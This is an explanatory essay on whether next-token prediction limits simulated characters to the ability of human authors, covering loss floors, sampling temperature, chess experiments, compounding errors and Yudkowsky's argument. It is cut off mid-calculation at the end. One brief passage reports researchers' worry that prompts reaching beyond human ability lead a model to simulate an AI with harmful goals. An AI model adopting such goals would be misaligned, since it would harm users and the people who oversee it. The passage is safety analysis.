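# Whether next-token prediction caps simulated characters at the ability of human text authors

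## What a text predictor learns and what a simulated character is

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are first trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and they can produce the words of many different characters, from a rude customer to a physics professor. Researchers disagree about the ceiling claim, the view that such a character cannot be more capable than the people whose writing the network learned to predict.

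Chess makes the question measurable. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small networks on games from the website lichess.org, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received each game as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with its result, but no rules, pictures of the board or ratings. The first network was trained only to continue transcripts as players rated 1000 or below would have continued them, blunders included, so it is hard to see why it should play any better than they did.

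### The training objective and its floor

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or, in the chess networks, single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Pretraining, the first phase of training, adjusts the network to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of documents. A network that has only been pretrained is a base model. Here, "predictor" means the trained network as a whole.

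Cross-entropy loss measures how well the predictor does. At each position the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that really came next: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, nothing for certainty. The loss is the average of these penalties. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q the predictor's, then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

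The first term, the entropy H(p), is the uncertainty in the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q instead of the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

If an author at some point writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.5146 + 0.3 × 1.7370 = 0.881 bits, and no predictor can have a lower average loss at that point.

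| Probability the predictor gives to A | Cross-entropy loss (bits) | Excess over the floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 1.0 | infinite | infinite |

Suppose now that A is the right move and B is a blunder. The predictor with the lowest loss gives the blunder a probability of exactly 30%, the rate at which the author plays it. A predictor that gives the right move 90% has a higher loss than one that gives each move 50%, and one that gives the blunder 0% has an infinite loss as soon as the author blunders. Pretraining therefore pushes the predictor towards the author's habits, good and bad, which is the main reason the ceiling claim seems plausible.

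Bigger networks and more data cannot reduce a model's loss below the entropy of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that they shrink the divergence term, while the entropy is exactly the loss of the best possible predictor. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also states that the minimum loss depends only on the data. It adds that this minimum falls as the preceding text gets longer, so an author is harder to predict in the first line than on the tenth page.

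Base models have come fairly close to this ideal. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the floor at about 0.593 bits per byte when the model gets 512 bytes of context. The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The floor is extrapolated from the losses of published models, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The paper also measures calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time. For the Pythia and Qwen families of base models, the probability of the top token differed from its actual frequency by about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on average. But a predictor could be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless if it ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language.

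The loss determines which outputs score well, but not how the network computes them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Helices are not part of the definition of cross-entropy, but training produced them because they lowered the loss. We therefore can't tell from the objective alone which abilities a predictor will have.

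### From probabilities to text

A predictor outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure, usually sampling, turns them into text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the predictor again on the longer text. Sampling from a perfect predictor of the author above yields A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so it reproduces blunders at the same rate as the author made them.

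Most systems let the user change this with a setting called temperature, written τ. The standard form raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_τ(x) = q(x)^(1/τ) / Σ_y q(y)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the probability of A rises from 70% to 84%, at τ = 0.25 it rises to 97%, and as τ approaches zero the procedure always picks A. Low-temperature sampling can thus turn a player who blunders three times in ten into one who does not blunder here, without any further training. This helps only where the more frequent choice is also the better one. If the author blundered more often than not, lowering the temperature would make the blunder more likely.

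Temperature acts on one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering it is different from favouring the most probable whole texts. Suppose a question has three possible replies: "yes, always" with probability 0.4, "no, never" with 0.3 and "no, sometimes" with 0.3. The most likely reply begins with "yes", but the more likely first word is "no". At τ = 0.5, token-by-token sampling cuts the probability of "yes, always" from 40% to 31%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete replies would raise it to 47%. A poor answer may therefore be partly due to the sampling procedure as well as the predictor.

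Conditioning a predictor means choosing the text it continues so that it gives high probability to the words of a particular kind of author or character. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as evidence, so the predictor's continuation reflects the state of the world most likely to have led to the text so far. In one example, the prompt implies that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might continue with a return home to his family, while one with better information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might continue with an earthquake.

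Hubinger and colleagues also point out, however, that one can condition a text predictor on words but not on the facts behind them. A heading that attributes an essay to a great mathematician makes great mathematics more likely, but the essay could still be by a forger or a novelist, or the file could be mislabelled.

### The predictor and its characters

The most influential account of simulated characters is *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, a base model continues texts according to the patterns of language and genre, much as events unfold according to the laws of physics. On this account, the model fits none of the categories into which earlier writers on AI risk had sorted future systems, which were agents with their own goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus called the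 system that continues the text a simulator, and the people and things that appear in the text simulacra. Here, "character" means a simulacrum with a voice.

One anecdote in the summary shows why the distinction matters for ability. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a good one. The network had not changed, but the second prompt called for a text in which a very intelligent speaker answers, while the first left the speaker unspecified. A weak answer from one character is therefore poor evidence about what the predictor has learned.

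Shanahan and colleagues add that a predictor need not settle on one character. They use the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and sticks to it while another player tries to guess it. A chatbot in the first role instead generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the text of a conversation at any point is consistent with a range of possible characters, and each new line narrows that range.

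Janus proposed that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the predictor's own ability. Hubinger and colleagues think this is basically right. The proposal doesn't mention the ability of the humans who wrote the training text. It settles little by itself, because it leaves open how capable a predictor can become by learning from human text, and whether any prompt would produce a character that uses all of that capability.

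The assistants most people talk to have gone through a further stage called post-training. Developers take a base model, give it dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. They may train the network to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the network instead produces its own replies, each reply receives a score, and training strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not a person would have written it. The score can come from a model of human raters' preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) still distinguish the assistant from the network that produces its words, and regard post-training as selecting and refining one of the many characters learned in pretraining.

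### Three claims and four heights

Arguments about a human ceiling tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Learning from human text cannot take the predictor beyond human ability.
- The characters that one samples from a base model cannot exceed the people who wrote the training text. This is the ceiling claim proper.
- The assistant that comes out of post-training cannot exceed those people either.

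A network might assign excellent probabilities to experimental outcomes that no scientist could foresee. If it is prompted for a scientist's forecast, the likeliest continuation may still be the mediocre forecast that a scientist would have written, so the character would lack the predictor's superhuman ability. A limit on single predictions also does not necessarily apply to characters. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that writes out its reasoning step by step gets more computation than one prediction allows, so a character with room to work may solve problems that the predictor could not answer at once. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen assistant replies that no author would have produced, even if the base model's characters are capped at human ability.

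Papers on this question do not all study the same kind of model. Zhang and colleagues set post-training aside in a footnote, and Shanahan and colleagues focus mainly on the base model. Applying their conclusions to today's post-trained assistants requires further argument.

A cap must also be set at a particular level of ability, and "the people who wrote the text" doesn't specify which. Suppose three authors take a test of 20 questions and get 8, 10 and 12 right. The average author scores 10 and the best scores 12. Because they know different things, there may be 17 questions that at least one of them can answer, for a joint score of 17. Some hypothetical human with the right training and enough time might be able to answer two more, while no human could answer the last. A character that scores 15 does better than any individual author but worse than the authors jointly.

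Writers on this question use different benchmarks for human ability. In the idealised setting of Zhang and colleagues, a perfect predictor of a mixed group of authors reproduces the average of their distributions, so unmodified sampling matches their average score. They use "transcendence" to mean beating the best author in the group. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its simulacra. That is closer to the combined ability of all the authors, but it is a minimum for the simulator and does not guarantee that any single character reaches the sum.

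A chess network trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below played at around 1500 when its sampling temperature was close to zero. That is well above the best player it learned from and still far below a grandmaster.

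## The case that imitation stops at human ability

The chess networks outplayed the people in their training data only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature. They also prove that without such a change, even an ideal model could not have beaten the best of those players.

### The average of the authors

Suppose k players produced the data, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that player i makes move y in position x. In each position the data show the move of one player, picked at random, with every player equally likely. The data then follow the mixture

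f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) gives each move a score, and R(f) is the average score of a player or model f over the test positions. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss reproduces f̄ exactly, and its score is

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The equality holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so halving the probability of a move halves what it adds to the expected reward. The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. Zhang and colleagues call this result Proposition 1.

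If player A finds the right move in 40% of positions and player B finds it in 60%, a perfect model of the two finds it in (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 50%, which is better than A and worse than B. More games or a bigger network would not help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution. The proof also holds when y is a complete answer instead of a single move, so a perfect predictor sampled token by token produces each answer exactly as often as the authors do.

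The proposition depends on several assumptions, and the equal mixture matters most for real text. Suppose that half the test positions are openings and half are endgames, and that A is good at openings and B at endgames:

| | Openings | Endgames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Player B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model, both players equally common everywhere | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
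| Model, A supplies all openings and B all endgames | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the model beats both players with no change to the sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that such unequal weights might allow transcendence and leave the analysis to later work. Real text is often closer to the last row than to the one above it, because physicists write most of the physics and tax lawyers most of the tax law. Linearity still sets a limit, but a higher one, because the model's expected score on any single question is a weighted average of the authors' scores and so cannot beat the best author on that question. For the three authors in the earlier 20-question test, the limit rises from their average score of 10 to their joint score of 17.

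Proposition 1 also assumes a perfect fit. Real networks only approximate the human distribution, and some of their errors could improve their play. For example, the earlier predictor that gave the right move a probability of 90% instead of 70% would play better chess than the author, despite its higher loss.

The proof also assumes that every test input could have appeared in training. But in practice, most chess games have reached a position that no earlier game contains after about move 15, so the network has to generalise from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues say that extending their theory to reasoning, or to new combinations of known ideas, would require dropping this assumption.

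The last assumption is unmodified sampling, which lowering the temperature gives up.

### A writer's idea of brilliance

Even if a prompt introduces the speaker as the greatest physicist who ever lived, the predictor gets the lowest loss by predicting what people would write for that speaker, because people wrote almost all the speeches of great physicists in the training text, including the invented ones. If a novelist with ordinary mathematical ability has a fictional genius present a proof, the most likely text is what the novelist would write, perhaps some confident phrases, a formula from a textbook and the amazement of the other characters. A correct proof of an unproved conjecture would be a bad prediction, because the novelist could not have written one.

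An author can make a character look cleverer than the author is, up to a point. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, so the detective solves in a minute a puzzle the writer never had to solve. A playwright can spend a week on a reply that a character gives at once. Both tricks depend on the author's control over the problem. They don't help when a user asks a simulated genius about a real disease whose cause nobody knows, because no author has arranged the answer.

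This reasoning is consistent with the good answer that a user got by asking how a super-smart AI would reply, since a clever person could also have written it. Better answers from better prompts are evidence against a human ceiling only if they are better than what people can write.

Experts also wrote part of the training text. A prompt laid out like a research paper, with the notation and references of a leading specialist, makes that specialist a more likely author than a novelist. Under this argument, a character can therefore be as able as the best author the prompt makes probable. The argument assumes that the prompt makes a human author probable, so it does not cover prompts that make an AI author more likely.

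### Any conceivable human

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish imitating particular people from predicting people in general. They see no reason to think that a model trained purely to imitate would generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. A model trained to predict people in general might do so, because it could infer that under some conditions there would be people more capable than any whose writing it has seen.

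One example is a prompt that shows a researcher starting a project, followed by a document from a year later. To predict the document well, the network has to infer what the researcher would have learned in the meantime. The prompt could instead describe a larger team, or a project longer than any in history, with the final report as the document to predict.

An imitator and a predictor in this sense could have the same loss on ordinary text. They would differ on the report of a research institute that never existed, where the imitator could draw only on the habits of known researchers, while the predictor could use some understanding of how research proceeds. So finding out which of the two a network is would require testing it on prompts unlike its training text, with answers that someone can check.

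Hubinger and colleagues also see a limit to what predicting people can achieve. Careful prompting might reach whatever "any conceivable human or group of humans could do", but no further. If a prompt calls for something beyond any human society, the model has to predict what an AI would write. They consider this dangerous because the predicted AI might have harmful goals. Their limit therefore applies to what one can safely get by predicting humans, and the same network might still produce more capable text by predicting an AI. They hope to extend safe prompting from the ability of a median human towards that of the best conceivable one.

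The best conceivable human would be far more capable than most people who write on the internet, although nobody has measured that ability. Ten thousand excellent scientists who worked together for a century might solve problems that nobody alive can solve. Hubinger and colleagues expect their approach to reach "narrowly superhuman" results, meaning superhuman performance on individual tasks. A character with that ability would be more capable than the people who wrote the training text, so the ceiling claim as defined here would be false, even though characters would still be limited to what the best conceivable human could do. Chess at the strength of the best engines may be beyond that limit, since no human player has come close to it.

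### Knowledge that nobody has written down

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of the view that human data is not enough. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field of reinforcement learning. They write that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but that on its own it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics".

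One argument for a limit at human ability is that developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. A shortage of data would slow progress, but it does not show that progress must stop at a human level, since a network might learn more from the same text.

Another reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people now understand, so existing data cannot contain them. This is more convincing for discoveries that depend on unrecorded facts about the world, as the mass of an undiscovered particle may. A new theorem follows from axioms that textbooks already state, and the best move in a chess position follows from the rules. Finding these requires more computation, not more data, and a predictor that reasons well could in principle do it.

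Silver and Sutton also argue that a system inherits the mistaken assumptions of the people it learns from. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without similar contact with the world, they write, an AI system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

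The history of physics gives this argument only partial support. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A record written by people with a wrong theory can therefore contain evidence against that theory. This example doesn't show whether a predictor trained on that record would find the better theory. Even if it did, an essay it wrote in the voice of an 1890s physicist would still be Newtonian.

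Another argument is that if people score a model's outputs during post-training without seeing the consequences, the model cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton call the result an impenetrable ceiling. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the problem with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Human experts commenting on the game thought the move was a mistake, but it proved to be a key to the win. If experts had been rating each move, they might have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

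But raters can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. A mathematician may need only an afternoon to check a proof that would have taken years to find. So this ceiling is what raters can recognise, which in mathematics may be well above what they can do. In Go it was lower, because the value of move 37 became clear only as the game went on. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurable outcomes instead, such as exam results or the strength of a material.

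Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that experience can add to human data, but it does not show how far a model could have got by prediction alone. Testing that would require the same network and computing budget without the reinforcement learning.

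Both researchers have since built companies around the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and was valued at $5 billion in April 2026. Kahn also quotes Silver saying on an April 2025 podcast that going beyond human knowledge needs "a different type of method". Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In the interview, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

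In the same interview, Sutton rejects synthetic data (machine-generated training material) as a replacement for the human text that is running out. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* gives two reasons: no one can synthesise data for other people's minds, and any simulation of the world is tiny compared with the world itself. Proposition 1 supports his view in one simple case. If a new network learns from text generated by unmodified sampling from a perfect predictor, it ends up with the same distribution and average score as that predictor. Generated data can help only if something else is added, such as a check that removes wrong answers.

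### Errors that compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection, which applies to any system that samples one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

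PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces this formula from LeCun's slides, along with its condition, "assuming independence of errors". Even small error rates ruin long answers:

| Chance of a fatal error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

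In posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but denies that it can remove the problem. If e falls to a tenth of its value, answers can be about ten times longer at the same success rate, as the diagonals of the table show.

We can expect such errors because the network's input during pretraining comes only from the training collection, but when it generates text, its input increasingly consists of its own output. If it is analysing a chess game and wrongly writes that White has lost a rook, the next sentences will tend to build on that mistake, and the analysis will become less like anything in a chess book.

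This drift requires an imperfect predictor. A perfect predictor, sampled faithfully, produces texts of any length exactly as often as they occur in the human distribution. Proposition 1 requires a perfect fit, so it and the compounding argument can't both apply at full strength to the same model.

The imperfections of current models are small per token but add up over a text. Kimi-K2-Base, the best base model in the scaling study by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, was about 0.045 bits per byte above the estimated floor. Over 1,000 bytes, less than a page, that adds up to 45 bits, so the model gives a typical human passage a probability about 2⁴⁵ times lower than its true one. This gap has little to do with correctness. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out, the ratio of the model's probability to the true one generally shrinks exponentially as sequences get longer,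 and text outside the training distribution can still be coherent and true. There are many correct ways to explain a theorem, and a model can produce them with the wrong frequencies without making a mistake.

People also make mistakes as they write, and if they could not go back, the formula would rule out long correct books. But writers reread, notice contradictions and correct them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and that the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether generation might instead correct itself.

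A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that at each token a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability r. After n tokens the probability of being on track is

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. If e is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1 in 50, so that a repair takes 50 tokens on average, the probability of being on track settles at about 95%. For the same error rate, LeCun's formula gives 0.005% at 10,000 tokens. Being on track at the end is a weaker requirement than never having made an error, but it is usually enough for a user who wants a correct final answer.

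Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, similarly considers the algebra sound but leaves open whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems, especially those that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output. AlphaProof's proof checker, for example, rejects invalid steps, so an error need not spread to later steps.

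Mathematics without a formal checker also gives some evidence. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that current models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of working and reaches a correct solution half the time. If it could not recover from any error, its rate of fatal errors could be at most about 1 in 29,000 tokens. Such models therefore either make extremely few fatal errors or repair many of the errors they make, and in either case LeCun's formula leaves room for long and difficult work. The example is weaker evidence about base models, because the models Brown had in mind have generally also been through post-training. Published text leaves out most of its writers' false starts, so a network trained only to continue such text may have seen little self-correction.

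### Where each argument puts the limit

Only Silver and Sutton's argument about human data applies to the predictor itself. The other arguments are about limits on what one can get out of the predictor, and they place those limits at very different levels of ability.

| Argument | What it limits, if it works | Where the limit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1, authors mixed equally | Characters sampled from an ideal base model | The authors' average score |
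| The same reasoning, authors mixed unequally | Characters sampled from an ideal base model | The best author on each question |
| A writer's idea of brilliance | Characters that a prompt describes as brilliant | The best author whom the prompt makes probable |
| Hubinger and colleagues on pure imitation | Models that only imitate | The people they imitate |
| Hubinger and colleagues on predicting humans | Characters whom the predictor takes to be human | Any conceivable human or group of humans |
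| Silver and Sutton on human data | The predictor and everything built on it without new experience | What people already know |
| Silver and Sutton on human ratings | Assistants trained on those ratings | What raters can recognise as good |
| LeCun on compounding errors | The length of a correct answer | No fixed level of ability: below humans on long tasks, no limit on short ones |

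## The case that prediction demands more than writing

Most arguments for a human ceiling start from what people can write, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from what a system would need in order to predict that writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models, but the argument applies to any text predictor.) He thinks the difficulty of this task isn't capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because a writer can put down whatever comes to mind, while a predictor has to work out what that particular writer will put down.

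His examples are hard for different reasons. In some, the preceding text determines the next words, but working them out takes more time than a predictor has. In others, the difficulty comes from the world the text describes or the mind of its writer.

### Text that is quick to write and slow to predict

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick two primes and multiply them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The product comes first in the text, so the predictor has to factor it. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for large numbers on an ordinary computer, although nobody has proved that none exists, as O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) note in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*.

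Some web pages do print a number followed by its prime factors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit number and then its two 135-digit prime factors, which Weis found with Claude's help in September 2026. Weis could not start from the primes, because the number came from a public challenge that gave only the product. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years. Writing such text is easier than predicting it only if the writer starts from the primes, as the author of a tutorial on encryption keys does.

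If the tutorial gives the primes before the product, the predictor only has to multiply. The line contains the same total uncertainty in either order, since all of it comes from the writer's random choice of primes. But when the product comes first, it fixes the factors, so they add no entropy. The floor on the loss therefore depends only on what the earlier text leaves undetermined, not on how long the rest takes to calculate.

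Texts often give outcomes before the events that led to them. A newspaper prints the score above the match report, and a scientific paper puts its findings in the abstract. As an extreme case, one commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a perfect predictor of pages that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs could solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check, but did not expect any real network to predict that well.

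Hashes are another example. A hash function turns a text into a short string of letters and digits, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can make a list of passwords and their hashes, but if each hash comes before its password, the predictor has to recover the password from the hash. If the password is common, the predictor could try likely candidates or remember the pair from another page. If it is long and random, no known method does much better than trying every possibility.

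Yudkowsky contrasts next-token prediction with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. A network that only has to produce a convincing example can choose its own password, hash it and print the two in either order. A predictor loses that freedom when the text gives it someone else's hash and it has to predict the password. A character asked to factor a given number is in the same position, since the user can detect any wrong answer by multiplying the factors.

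Limited time also makes it hard to predict text that people worked on for hours or days. A person may need an hour to write a rap battle, while the predictor gets one pass through its layers for each token, perhaps a couple of hundred steps in a row. But it can use more than the computation in that one pass. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that later tokens can draw on the computation at earlier ones, and that training adjusts the earlier computation to make it useful later. A network could therefore start working on a rhyme several words before it needs one. The predictor can also use the work the writer has already put on the page. By the last line of a proof, the difficult ideas are there to read, so the shortage of time matters most where a new idea first appears.

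### Reports of things nobody foresaw

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it when the writer is reporting something that happened. A scientist writing the results section of a paper records what the instruments showed, but a predictor has to work out the results from only the introduction and methods. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* observes that if people could do this, they would not have needed to run the experiment. Similarly, a reporter only has to find out who won an election, while a predictor has to forecast the winner. Yudkowsky makes the general point, borrowed from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that text is the shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes.

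*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease they do not understand. One patient farms bats, arrives with a cough and later runs a fever. The doctors only have to record what happens, but a network predicting such notes can lower its loss by learning what leads to the fever.

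Suppose that half the patients have been near bats, and that 80% of these patients develop a fever, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all patients then get a fever, so a predictor that ignores the bats has a loss of 1 bit per outcome. A predictor that has learned the connection has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Using this connection, which the doctors may all have missed, lowers the loss by 0.28 bits per patient.

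This works only because the notes contain the evidence. If an experiment's outcome depends on something that no earlier text reflects, the outcome is part of the entropy, and a predictor can do no better than spread its probability over the possible results. Researchers can measure how often models do better than that by having the models forecast results they have not seen.

Nardo extends the argument to text whose content did not come from human thought, such as a large set of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. People may have uploaded the games, but a predictor would have to learn chess at Stockfish's level to reach the lowest possible loss on them. The essay offers this as a counterexample to the intuition that a model only needs to model people, since things nobody knows, such as the genome of the next pandemic virus, aren't in the text.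 Nardo also describes how one could use such a predictor as a chess engine, by starting a transcript with a heading that names two Stockfish engines as the players, playing the move the model predicts, and repeating.

In Proposition 1's terms, Stockfish is one of the authors, and a character that plays as Stockfish could be as strong as Stockfish. The ceiling claim limits characters to the ability of the people who wrote the training text, so it would be false for chess even with unmodified sampling. But if developers removed the engine games, the predictor's target would again be human chess. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued, even a brilliant model of how Magnus Carlsen plays would then lose to Stockfish.

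Nardo argues only that human authorship of the web does not rule out a language model learning to play like this, and accepts that the model's architecture may not be able to hold a good chess engine. Commenters on the essay mention stock prices as another record that people publish but do not produce by their own skill. Predicting stock prices perfectly would take extraordinary ability, if it is possible at all.

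Much of the text that models now learn from was itself generated by language models, some of it found on the web and some produced by developers for training. In a later review of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter says that the question of a model trained only on human text was of only academic interest by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and other kinds of training.

AI-written text does not automatically raise the limit. A page by a model that writes no better than people does not train a predictor to surpass people at what the page discusses. But some AI-written text now goes beyond what any person had managed. In November 2026, for example, a research version of Claude proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. Mathematicians had sought this result, which Eisele mentions, for decades. A later model that trains on the proof will have to predict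 steps that no human had found.

### Predicting another mind

Language models learn to predict human errors, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from imitating them. A predictor with a low loss has to anticipate mistakes that the person making them does not. The author in the earlier example blundered in 30% of positions, so a predictor that knew only this rate had a loss of 0.881 bits per move. Suppose that half the positions are tricky, and that the author blunders in 55% of those and 5% of the rest. A predictor that can tell the two kinds apart has an average loss of 0.640 bits per move. To achieve this 0.24-bit reduction, it has to recognise which positions are likely to mislead the author, and an author who could do that would presumably take more care over them.

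Predicting an error does not always take more ability than making it. For example, a schoolchild who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 38 = 26. A predictor can predict this answer by following the child's rule, without knowing that the correct answer is 14. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticised the post, argues that for systematic errors the simplest method is often to emulate the process that led to them. Random errors are about as predictable as lottery numbers. A predictor may, however, need unusual ability to infer from two or three earlier answers which of many possible rules the child is using.

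Yudkowsky argues that, for people in general, working out exactly who is speaking looks like harder mental work than being that person. He also argues that the predictor may think quite differently from the writer, just as people don't predict how flint will break by behaving like flint. Being able to predict a person's mistakes does not make the predictor equally prone to them, any more than playing a fool makes an actress foolish.

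Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who effortlessly makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a probability of 20%, perhaps after reading everything the speaker had ever posted online, would be far more capable than the speaker. Yudkowsky says GPT models are not at this level.

The difficulty here comes entirely from the speaker's mind, and most of what happens there leaves no trace in any text. The word may therefore be almost random to a predictor that sees only text. Kulveit considers predicting it with 20% probability so far out of reach that it belongs in a philosophical thought experiment, and says a system with limited resources would have little reason to try. The example shows that prediction can be much harder than speech, but it gives the weakest reason to expect training to produce a superhuman ability.

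### What one line of factors is worth

Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers either. But factoring has the advantage that we can calculate how much the ability would lower the loss. Take the product of two random 512-bit primes, in a text that lists the product first. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the standard approximation for the number of primes below 2ᵏ:

π(2ᵏ) ≈ 2ᵏ / (k ln 2)

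For k = 512, there are about 2⁵⁰³·⁵ primes of at most k bits. Roughly half of them are a full 512 bits long, which leaves about 2⁵⁰²·⁵ candidates for the first factor. A predictor that cannot factor can do little better than spread its probability evenly over these candidates, so its log loss on the first factor is about 500 bits. A predictor that can factor has almost no loss. In either case, the loss on the second factor is small if the predictor can divide.

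If one such line occurs in every billion tokens, the ability to factor lowers the average loss by

500 / 10⁹ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token

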